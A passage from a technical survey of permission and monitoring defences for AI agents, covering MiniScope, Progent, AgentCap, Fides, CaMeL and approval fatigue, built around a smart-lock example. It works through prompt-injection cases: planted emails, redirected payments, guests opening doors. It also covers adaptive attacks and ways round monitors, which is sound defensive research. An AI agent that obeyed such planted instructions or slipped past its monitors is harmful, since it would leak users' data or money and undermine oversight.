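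Silverlock would use records of past runs to correct the templates. The system proposes removing a permission that goes unused over many successful runs, and adding one if its refusal keeps coinciding with failed work. A person reviews each proposal because both signals can mislead. An attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. This approach suits a company that runs the same job every night better than a household whose agent gets a new kind of request each day.

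### Rules derived from the task

If people can't write rules for every task, software could derive them from the task. Leaving the choice to the agent's own model is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. MiniScope, Progent and Conseca (proposed by Tsai and Bagdasarian) therefore set the limits outside the agent, though they use different information to do so.

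MiniScope takes the agent's plan, a list of calls to a service, and computes the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers it. Overlap between scopes complicates this. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 API methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

Let $x_v$ be 1 if the grant includes scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $V_e$ be the scopes that allow call $e$. MiniScope then solves

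$$\min \sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } e \text{ in the plan.}$$

MiniScope requests the scopes that cover a plan while allowing the fewest methods in total. Suppose a lock maker has a scope for reading door states that allows four methods, one for moving bolts that allows six, and one for the whole home that allows thirty. A plan that checks the front door and then unlocks it needs either the first two scopes, which together allow ten methods, or the third alone, which allows thirty. MiniScope requests the first two.

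Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They had a language model invent the users' requests because little public data exists. They then asked five models to choose scopes for the same plans. Commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. On requests involving several applications, GPT 5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's on average, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

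These figures measure agreement with MiniScope's own definition of the best answer. Because that definition counts methods, it ranks a scope with one method that deletes a mailbox as less access than a scope with two that read it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the set with the fewest methods is unique. If one sufficient grant exposes the calendar and another exposes the mailbox, neither is simply less access than the other, and the householder may care a great deal which one the agent gets.

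In MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to outside services with those their listed functions needed. Six connections requested more access than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connection requested 12 when it needed 5. The extra permissions allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and events, although its interface advertised only reading.

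But the solver finds the least access for the plan it receives, and a hostile message may already have changed that plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail. The user has to notice that a reply shouldn't require that much access. MiniScope doesn't detect attacks that stay within a scope the user has already granted, such as changing the recipient of a message.

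**Progent** can restrict the recipient, because its rules cover the arguments of a call as well as the tool. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that rules $P$ allow. A separate solver checks whether the proposed rules $P'$ satisfy

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent automatically applies a rule change that only narrows the agent's access, but it requires approval if the new rules allow even one call that the old ones didn't.

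In the Slack example, the first rules allow only a search for the email with the list. After the agent reads that email, the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post on Slack, which needs approval. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect immediately. The agent then reads an email with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule allowing the forwarding, the solver detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions and therefore needs approval.

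However, the solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate, because the helpful email and the hostile one reach the agent in the same way. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, only 6% of changes needed approval. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Progent's good results against attacks there therefore did not depend on careful approval, and they belong with other tests of per-call checks.

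Progent's rules can also be too narrow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) found in *AGENTCAP* that the rules often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments the model hadn't predicted. In their comparison, an agent using GPT-4o completed 68% of harmless tasks under Progent and 78% under their own system, AgentCap.

Conseca also has a language model write the rules, but shows the model only the user's request and information that the developer trusts. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. Given the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the model banned deletion and allowed the agent to send mail only from the user, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

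In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca, about as many as with the loose rules. The researchers planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in its urgent emails. The result is encouraging but preliminary, since the researchers invented the tasks and planted only this one instruction.

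Conseca hides untrusted material from the rule writer so that an email can't widen the agent's access. This makes the Slack job difficult, because the rule writer can't see the list of actions and so can't predict which permissions they need. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how a hijacked agent could guess the rules and propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do what the attacker wants.

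### Asking the user

When the software can't determine whether the agent should have more access, it usually shows a person a description of the action to approve or reject. The value of this approval prompt depends on whether the person reads and understands the description.

Users may grant an AI agent access without reviewing it, as many did with phone apps. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

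Coding agents ask for permission far more often than phones did, because each job can involve dozens of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. More revealingly, people in a test with dangerous commands blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website that reported on the same study. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

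Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts, would explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why people who had seen few prompts still let through about five in six dangerous commands.

This may be partly because the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed, such as what code a command would run.

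Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of incidents with agents had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions this way, after adjusting for how much they used agents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The answers are self-reported, and the link may have some other cause, but the survey offers little support for relying on warnings and training.

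Experience may not make people better at deciding how much access to grant. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. They also took longer over their reviews, so these figures don't establish that they had stopped paying attention. Reviewing code is a different job from answering permission prompts, so the result may not apply to those.

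An attacker can exploit fatigue by sending requests until somebody gives in. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always worked when the system set no limit on the number of prompts. With limits, it still worked 45–60% of the time against most designs tested. The approvers were programs, so the percentages may not apply to people.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. If the householder refuses to let the agent unlock the front door, the agent might reasonably try the side door, unless the refusal covers letting anyone into the house.

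### Fewer requests or automatic decisions

One response is to ask less often and make each request clearer. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject plans because they dislike the software design rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read them. The prompt "Unlock the front door from 14:00 to 14:15 today?" is also easier to judge than "Allow locks:control?".

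Grouping related calls reduces the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, without real users, and found that simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. When a language model played a security-conscious user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that required one for each method.

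Each way of asking the user for approval less often has a drawback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the methods used in products and found that they either gave the agent more freedom, as with an "always allow" button, or relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that somebody has to configure correctly. If the user instead approves a whole plan in advance, the plan may change as soon as the agent reads its first email.

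The other response is to let software decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents this as an alternative to sandboxes, which need new configuration for each added ability, and to turning off permission prompts, which is usually unsafe. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The classifier's performance didn't decline during long sessions. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans.

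On these figures, the classifier is much better at guarding against dangerous commands than a person clicking through one command after another. But Anthropic is evaluating its own product, and the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. The comparison also covers only the task that suits people least, so it doesn't show whether they would do better if asked one clear question about a serious action.

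The two approaches are compatible. Software could handle routine commands, and people could answer a few questions about actions that are serious or hard to reverse. *Approve What, Exactly?* supports reducing prompts in this way only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. In its simulations, an attacker could avoid prompts by splitting a large payment into small ones, but a limit on the total stopped this completely.

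The agent asks to open the door for the courier perhaps once a day, so the householder is hardly likely to tire of approving requests. A mistake is more likely to happen because the prompt leaves out which door the agent would open, for how long, or why.

### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

A person who judges permissions one at a time can approve a dangerous set without making an obvious mistake. An agent can leak private mail only if it can both read the mail and message outsiders. With both permissions, it can follow an instruction planted in one email and send the rest of the mailbox to whoever wrote it. The household's calendar shows when nobody will be home, so it becomes sensitive once an agent that can read it can also message strangers.

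One remedy is to forbid the combination. In AgentCap, whoever writes the rules assigns permissions to groups and states which groups an agent may not hold together. When the agent requests a permission, AgentCap checks those it already holds in the same session and refuses any that would complete a forbidden combination, so whichever permission the agent obtains first rules out the other. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes combining such bans with a maximum set of permissions for each job role and a classifier that estimates what the current task needs.

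When an agent requests protected data, Silverlock's proposed system removes the outgoing connections that the rules specify, waits until every component has confirmed the change, and then releases the data. The agent can't regain those connections during the task. A ban on having permission to read the data and use the connections at the same time would be too weak, because the text of an email stays in the model's context after the permission to read it has ended. In his example, the nightly accounting agent loses its access to outside firms when it reads the company's ledgers, but can still post a summary to the finance team.

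Splitting permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily remove the danger. If one agent reads the mail and passes a summary to another that can contact outsiders, the two together can leak the mail's contents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes examining the combined permissions of all an organization's agents before the agents run.

Rules against combinations can also conflict with other rules. AgentCap's policy analyser is a program that reads the rules before any agent runs and determines which permissions an agent could hold together. With $n$ permissions, it has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to classify. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, or 28 pairs. It found six prohibited pairs, and no permitted combination that would let an agent both read sensitive data and send it outside.

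The analyser also showed that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer's record. AgentCap can require an agent to hold one permission before it receives another, and here that requirement conflicted with a ban on holding both. For example, if an agent must hold permission to view records before it can receive permission to delete them, but may not hold both, no order of requests will succeed. Each rule might look sensible on its own, and without the analyser the company might discover the conflict only when a customer asked for their data to be erased.

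After correcting a similar conflict in a banking policy, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the analyser on the policy's 11 permissions. The analyser classified all 55 pairs, found that nine were prohibited, and confirmed that an agent could still obtain the permissions for each of six intended jobs.

The analyser relies on what the author has declared. If nobody has marked the calendar as sensitive, it won't report that an agent can read the calendar and message strangers. AgentCap also converts a ban on combining three groups into bans on each pair, so a rule meant to stop an agent from combining all three prevents it from combining any two. Some jobs need a combination that is dangerous in general. An assistant that summarizes private mail for a colleague has to read the mail and send a message, so a complete ban would make the job impossible. A narrower rule could allow both but fix the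 recipient, if something checks the recipient each time the agent sends a message.

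## Checking each action before it takes effect

A rule about who may receive an agent's messages has no effect unless a program, called the monitor, checks each message against the rule before the agent sends it. A planted instruction can change the action the model proposes, but it can't change how the monitor checks that action if the monitor only compares an account number with a list.

Common toolkits for building agents don't include such a check by default. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but unless the developer added a check, none verified that the values in a call were allowed before running the tool. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, a call that redirected the shop's payouts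 to a stranger's account went through LangChain's normal route unblocked. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a design that leaves the check to the developer and doesn't allege a specific vulnerability. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may run further checks.

An agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use, and the harm usually comes from the arguments it passes to the tool. Shi and colleagues compared Progent, whose rules cover arguments, with a defence that only removes the tools a task doesn't need. The simpler defence let more attacks through and caused more legitimate tasks to fail, because it could only allow or block each tool entirely.

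How often a monitor has to step in depends on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models against planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60%, though both groups had outliers. Companies that run many agents have a reason to choose the cheaper models.

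### One payment, step by step

AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao that forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, also checks every call. Its parts are a wrapper through which the agent reaches its tools, a policy engine that issues tokens, and a gateway that verifies them. The published banking rules include this one for sending money, shortened here:

```
grant send_money {
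  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

Suppose a householder asks the agent to pay a plumber and gives the plumber's account number.

1. AgentCap records the request as trusted, including the account number in it.
2. The agent obtains permission to read the bank balance, which the rule requires before any payment, and reads it.
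3. The model proposes a payment. It supplies the recipient and the amount, and declares an intent, "pay_bill".
4. The policy engine checks that the tool is in its catalogue, that the rule permits the declared intent, that the agent holds the required permission to read the balance, and that the payment wouldn't complete a forbidden combination. It also checks that the agent is not in isolation and has a high enough trust score, a running measure of its recent conduct.
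5. The engine looks up where the recipient's account number came from. It appears in the householder's request, so it passes.
6. The engine issues a signed token for this agent, session, action, resource and intent. The token expires after 30 seconds and allows one call.
7. The gateway verifies the signature, the expiry time and the remaining number of calls. It confirms that nobody has revoked the token and that the agent, action and resource match it. It then forwards the payment to the bank's tool.

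Suppose the agent has also read a list of past transactions, and somebody has planted an instruction in one of them to pay a different account. The model proposes the same tool with the same declared intent. Step 4 doesn't catch this because the model supplies the intent, and a hijacked model can still declare "pay_bill". Step 5 catches it because the new account number appears only in the transaction record, which the rules mark as untrusted, so the engine issues no token. AgentCap gives the agent the reason for the refusal, and the agent can carry on with the householder's request.

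The courier permission could work the same way. The grant would last from 14:00 to 14:15, but the agent would receive a token only when it asked for one at 14:03, and that token would allow a single unlocking.

The short lifetime and the one-call limit contribute less to security than they might seem to. In a small staged test, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with a version that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls. The reduced version admitted eight calls before reaching its call limit, because it couldn't distinguish the attacker's calls from the user's.

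The example also has two weak points. The rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from paying the plumber the wrong sum. The token names the action and the resource but not the recipient or the amount, so the gateway relies on the wrapper to send the same arguments that the engine checked. AgentCap therefore has to include the wrapper among its trusted parts.

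Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to produce a proposal.

### Results on two benchmarks

AgentDojo tests an agent in four simulated settings: a bank, a travel service, Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and files. The version that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases. In each attacked case, the agent is given one of the ordinary tasks, but something it reads while working contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to a stranger. InjecAgent is a similar benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases, in which the attacker tries to cause direct harm or extract private data.

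The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the agent carried out the action the attacker wanted. Utility is the share in which it completed the user's task.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap | Change in utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
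| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The reductions in successful attacks are large and appear with both models on both benchmarks. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o, the monitor stopped about three in five of the attacks that would have worked, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by almost 12 points. Some of that drop came from the monitor blocking legitimate calls that lacked a required earlier step or whose protected argument appeared nowhere in the trusted material.

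The zero attack success rates with GPT-5.4 depend on both the model and the monitor. AgentCap enforced the same rules with GPT-4o, and about 5% of the AgentDojo attacks got through, so the gaps in those rules were still there when GPT-5.4 was tested. GPT-5.4 presumably never proposed a harmful call that the rules allowed, but a different attack might lead it to do so.

Progent's own results look equally good. Shi and colleagues report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with an approver who accepted every expansion of the rules. On Agent Security Bench, a set of ten other scenarios, it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the AgentDojo protection came from the rules a model wrote at the start, before the agent had read anything an attacker could have altered. With those rules alone, attack success was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person with strong security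 awareness reviewed the first rules and each expansion, although few real users review permissions so carefully.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on the same 949 cases as AgentCap. With both models, attacks succeeded less often under AgentCap than under Progent. When attacked, the GPT-4o agent completed 59.64% of its tasks with Progent and 74.88% with AgentCap.

This comparison mixes the effect of the two mechanisms with the effect of who wrote the rules. The researchers wrote AgentCap's rules using the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, whereas GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules as each task began. The researchers froze AgentCap's rules before the test and included nothing that matched particular attack texts, which is good practice, but a company that deploys AgentCap would have to write rules for tasks it hasn't seen. The gap in utility may mainly show that people who know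 the tasks write better rules than GPT-4o does in a few seconds.

### How much a zero is worth

Each AgentCap figure comes from a single run, with no estimate of how much it would vary. Even so, a zero in 949 cases seems to put a tight limit on the true rate. If each attack succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 949 cases would be $(1-p)^{949}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

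$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/949} \approx 0.0032,$$

or about 0.3%. A higher rate than that would probably have produced at least one success.

But the 949 cases aren't independent, because they reuse 97 user tasks, each paired with about ten different attacker goals. A single rule, such as one that checks a payment's recipient, may decide dozens of cases in the same way. If all cases sharing a user task had the same outcome, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the same calculation would give a limit of about 3%. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases come from just 17 user tasks, so under the same extreme assumption, a result of zero there would be compatible with a true rate of about 16%. The real dependence is surely weaker, but nobody has measured it, so the 0.3% is a best case.

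*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so the attempts were related. The single-attempt figure still greatly understated what a persistent attacker could do.

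A monitor that follows fixed rules returns the same decision for the same call every time, so an agent can't get a forbidden payment approved by repeating the request. Repeated attempts can still lead the model to propose different calls, one of which the rules may allow.

Treating the benchmark figure as a probability has a more basic problem. The 0.3% would describe attacks drawn at random from the kind in the benchmark, but an attacker who finds one that works will use it again on every household with the same rules.

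### Attackers who know the defence

Checks on actions may prove weaker than early tests suggest, as other defences have. Many defences that tried to make models ignore planted instructions, or to detect them, reported attack success near zero on fixed sets of attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a team led by Nasr then attacked 12 of these defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Human attackers in the same study succeeded every time.

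An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence first and change the attack in response. To get past a monitor, the attacker must make the agent's model propose a harmful call that also satisfies the rules, which takes more than disguising a message. If a model writes the rules, the attacker can target that model too.

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the model that writes Progent's rules. They ran AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had the same model write the rules. They used an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine step somebody had already approved, hoping the model would write a rule allowing it. They repeated the whole test three times and averaged the attack success rates.

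| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording, chosen to get past the model that wrote the rules, was also less effective at making the agent act. If so, the low figure may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence. The office tasks don't help with the comparison, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions even without Progent.

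In this setup, protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle, but they openly acknowledge the limits of their tests. They tested eight user tasks in each of three settings, used one attack template, and did not use a method that automatically optimizes the attack text.

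Shi and colleagues had already run three adaptive attacks against Progent with GPT-4o, including one generated by an automated tool, and attack success rose only slightly. Both teams mostly attacked the process of changing the rules and found it fairly robust. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether an attacker who never needs to change the rules would do better.

Mellafe Zuvic tested a simpler monitor, ScopeGate, in which people write all the rules. ScopeGate checks that the tool is on an approved list, that protected arguments have approved values, that an amount is below a ceiling, and that the request has an identifier that prevents accidental repetition. It refuses any request that fails a check. An attacking model received the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to get past ScopeGate. In 29 of them it produced a well-formed but unauthorized call, and ScopeGate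 refused all 29. By the calculation above, even 29 independent failed attacks would be compatible with an attack success rate of nearly 10%.

A fixed set of 48 attacks was more revealing because it found a hole in an early version of the prototype. Computers can represent a value called "not a number", and any comparison between this value and a limit comes out false. The prototype had the right rule, a limit on amounts, but enforced it by rejecting only amounts greater than the limit, so "not a number" passed. The corrected version requires the amount to be an ordinary number within the allowed range.

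Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no adaptive test of AgentCap, so its scores of zero show only how it handles attacks that predate it.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

The attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o indicate where an adaptive attacker might start. They fall into three groups.

In some attacks, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something. A monitor that checks tool calls has nothing to check when an agent falsely tells a householder that the man at the door is a courier. The attack succeeds if the householder believes the message and opens the door.

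Other attacks depended on an argument that the rules didn't protect. The sample banking rule, for example, requires the recipient to come from a trusted source but doesn't restrict the amount. In the last group, the rules did protect the argument, but the attacker's value had arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A rule writer might label a calendar entry's description and forget its location, although the same outsider fills in both.

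Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify the last two groups as gaps in the rules rather than failures of enforcement. This is accurate and useful for fixing the gaps, but it matters less to the person who lost money. The people who left the gaps did so even though they had designed the system and could read every tool description in advance.

Some attacks don't need an instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) separates prompt injection from what it calls data injection, in which the attacker supplies false information and leaves the agent to act on it. In one example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a guide on a fake site and follows it, as the user asked. A forged courier notice with a false arrival time inside the permitted quarter of an hour would work the same way,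 and it contains no command for a detector to find.

Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task needs, such as one that steers an agent towards the attacker's product among several valid choices. Its designers explicitly exclude such attacks, and in their AgentDojo tests they left out two that aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored both in their comparison.

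### Keeping track of where data came from

One response is to have the monitor check what influenced a call as well as what the call would do. AgentCap does this for selected arguments by matching them against the sources in which they appeared. This works better for an account number, which the model copies exactly, than for a summary or a calculated sum. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor limited to tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

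Fides, a system from Microsoft, takes a stricter approach. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted. The other lists who may read it. When the model combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If $R(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of $x$, then

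$$R(x \text{ combined with } y) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Suppose the householder and a partner may read the calendar, and the householder and the lodger may read a note about the heating. A message based on both may go only to the householder.

Fides can apply two rules before each tool call. The first addresses hijacking directly by allowing an action with consequences only if the model chose the action and all its arguments based on trusted data. The second limits what a hijacked agent could reveal by allowing information to be sent only to people permitted to read it by its label.

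Applied naively, the first rule would make the household agent almost useless. Nobody can tell which parts of its context influenced a model's answer, so Fides has to assume that everything did. Once the agent has read a calendar entry that an outsider could have written, every later proposal counts as untrusted, and it can no longer unlock anything. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the main model:

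1. A tool returns some untrusted text, such as three emails.
2. Fides stores the text and gives the model only a name for it, such as "emails_0".
3. The model can use the name in a later call, for instance to send "emails_0" to the user on Slack. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without reading the emails.
4. Fides checks the labels, replaces the name with the stored text and makes the call.

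A strict version of the first rule would still refuse this call, because the message body is untrusted. The rule for sending messages can instead require the choice of tool and the recipient to come from trusted sources, and let the body come from any source.

When the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, a second model with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed form. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an attacker who wrote the text controls one bit. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept that much influence over an action. This is reasonable for many tasks, since one bit can't specify a new recipient or account. It is less reassuring when that bit alone determines the action, such as whether to open a door because a courier has arrived.

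Fides stopped every attack in its AgentDojo test when its policies were on. With them off, practical attacks succeeded against it and the other designs in the comparison, so hiding text behind names isn't enough to stop attacks by itself. Hiding text does help the agent complete more tasks under the same policies. Fides completed 8% more than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

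CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further in separating the plan from the data. A model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside material, and a special interpreter runs the program. Each value has a tag recording its source and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks the tags at every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. With CaMeL, the model had to read and write almost three times as much text.

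Both systems still leak some information. Fides tracks information that moves directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent turns the heating down only when the calendar says the family is away, anyone who can see the thermostat learns something about the calendar. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that would also cover such leaks, but rejected it because it would in effect forbid any visible action after the agent had read something private. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such indirect leaks in their own system.

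Labels can also go on tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which gives every agent, tool and database fixed attributes in advance, records how information travels between them, and applies rules to those routes. In the paper's smart-home test case, the owner asks the agent to read out messages that guests have left, and a guest tries to use the agent to open the front door. The attack was practical against SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. A SEAgent rule can block any route from guest messages to the door, or require the owner's approval first. The paper reports that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in its AgentDojo and InjecAgent tests.

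None of these systems works well for tasks in which outside text is supposed to trigger an action. An ordinary instruction such as "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" legitimately lets a stranger's email influence what the agent does. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. The stricter systems are also harder to adopt. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL and Fides require developers to replace the part of the agent that plans.

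### Conditions for a guarantee

Several of these systems offer guarantees that are valid but narrow. As before, $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow. Let $W$ be the set of calls the user would want. A working monitor ensures that every call that takes effect is in $A(P)$, but it can't ensure that the call is in $W$. An attacker can still use calls that are in $A(P)$ but outside $W$, and the monitor blocks legitimate calls that are in $W$ but outside $A(P)$. The benchmarks estimate the size of both groups for particular tasks, but no proof about the monitor makes either group smaller.

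Even the narrow guarantee depends on the classic conditions that the computer scientist James Anderson set out in 1972: every access must pass through the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

Agents make the first condition easy to break. When Progent runs as a separate program, it checks only the calls that pass through it, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's built-in tools can bypass it. Building Progent into the agent solves this but requires access to the agent's code. In the household, the monitor may check every command the agent sends to the lock, while an old automation on the home hub unlocks the front door whenever somebody sets the house to "welcome". An agent with permission to change that setting can then unlock the door without sending the lock a command.

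The rules must also be correct and come from a source an attacker can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic takes the strict position that no part of them may derive from a model's output at any stage, because an instruction that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. Progent deliberately breaks this requirement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. This can happen if the approver says yes to everything. The strict position seems practical for a lock or a bank account, where a few fixed rules cover most uses, but less so for an assistant whose tasks keep changing.

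Systems that track the origin of data need correct labels too. They generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes a stranger's message into a request unknowingly labels it as trusted. A missing label can also cause untrusted data to be treated as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of Fides trusts unlabelled data by default, which is more convenient than distrusting it but also more dangerous.

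Finally, a monitor checks a call against the facts it has at that moment, but those facts may change before the call takes effect. For example, the householder may cancel the delivery while the command is on its way to the lock.

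## Withdrawing a permission

If the courier firm cancels at 14:01, the householder wants the agent's access to the front door to end at once. If the permission is an entry in the lock's access list, the householder can delete it. A capability or a token is harder to take back, because the agent holds it and may have given copies to its helpers.

In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) considered several ways to take back a capability that programs can copy. The owner could replace it with a weaker one, but the receiver could keep the old one and have the rights of both. The operating system could search every program's memory for copies, but it would have to suspend all other activity during the search, and it couldn't easily tell this owner's copies from ones that somebody else had legitimately passed on. A flag that forbids copying would leave only one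 copy to erase, but a program could then no longer pass the capability to another program it calls. The owner could also change the resource's identifier, which is quick but cuts off everyone's access.

### An intermediary with a switch

Redell proposed that the owner keep the real capability and give out a capability for an intermediary. Suppose the home hub has the lock maker's permission to operate the front door. The hub creates a small program called a forwarder, which passes "unlock" requests on to the door, and gives the agent a reference to the forwarder. The householder's phone has a second reference, which can switch the forwarder off. When the phone uses it at 14:01, the forwarder discards its own reference to the door. The agent's reference can no longer unlock the door, and neither can any copy the agent gave to a helper, even if the householder never knew the helper existed.

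Forwarders can form a chain. In Redell's scheme, anyone who passes on a capability can add a link and so keep the power to withdraw what they passed on. If $Q_i$ is the set of operations that link $i$ currently allows, whoever is at the end of a chain of $n$ links can perform

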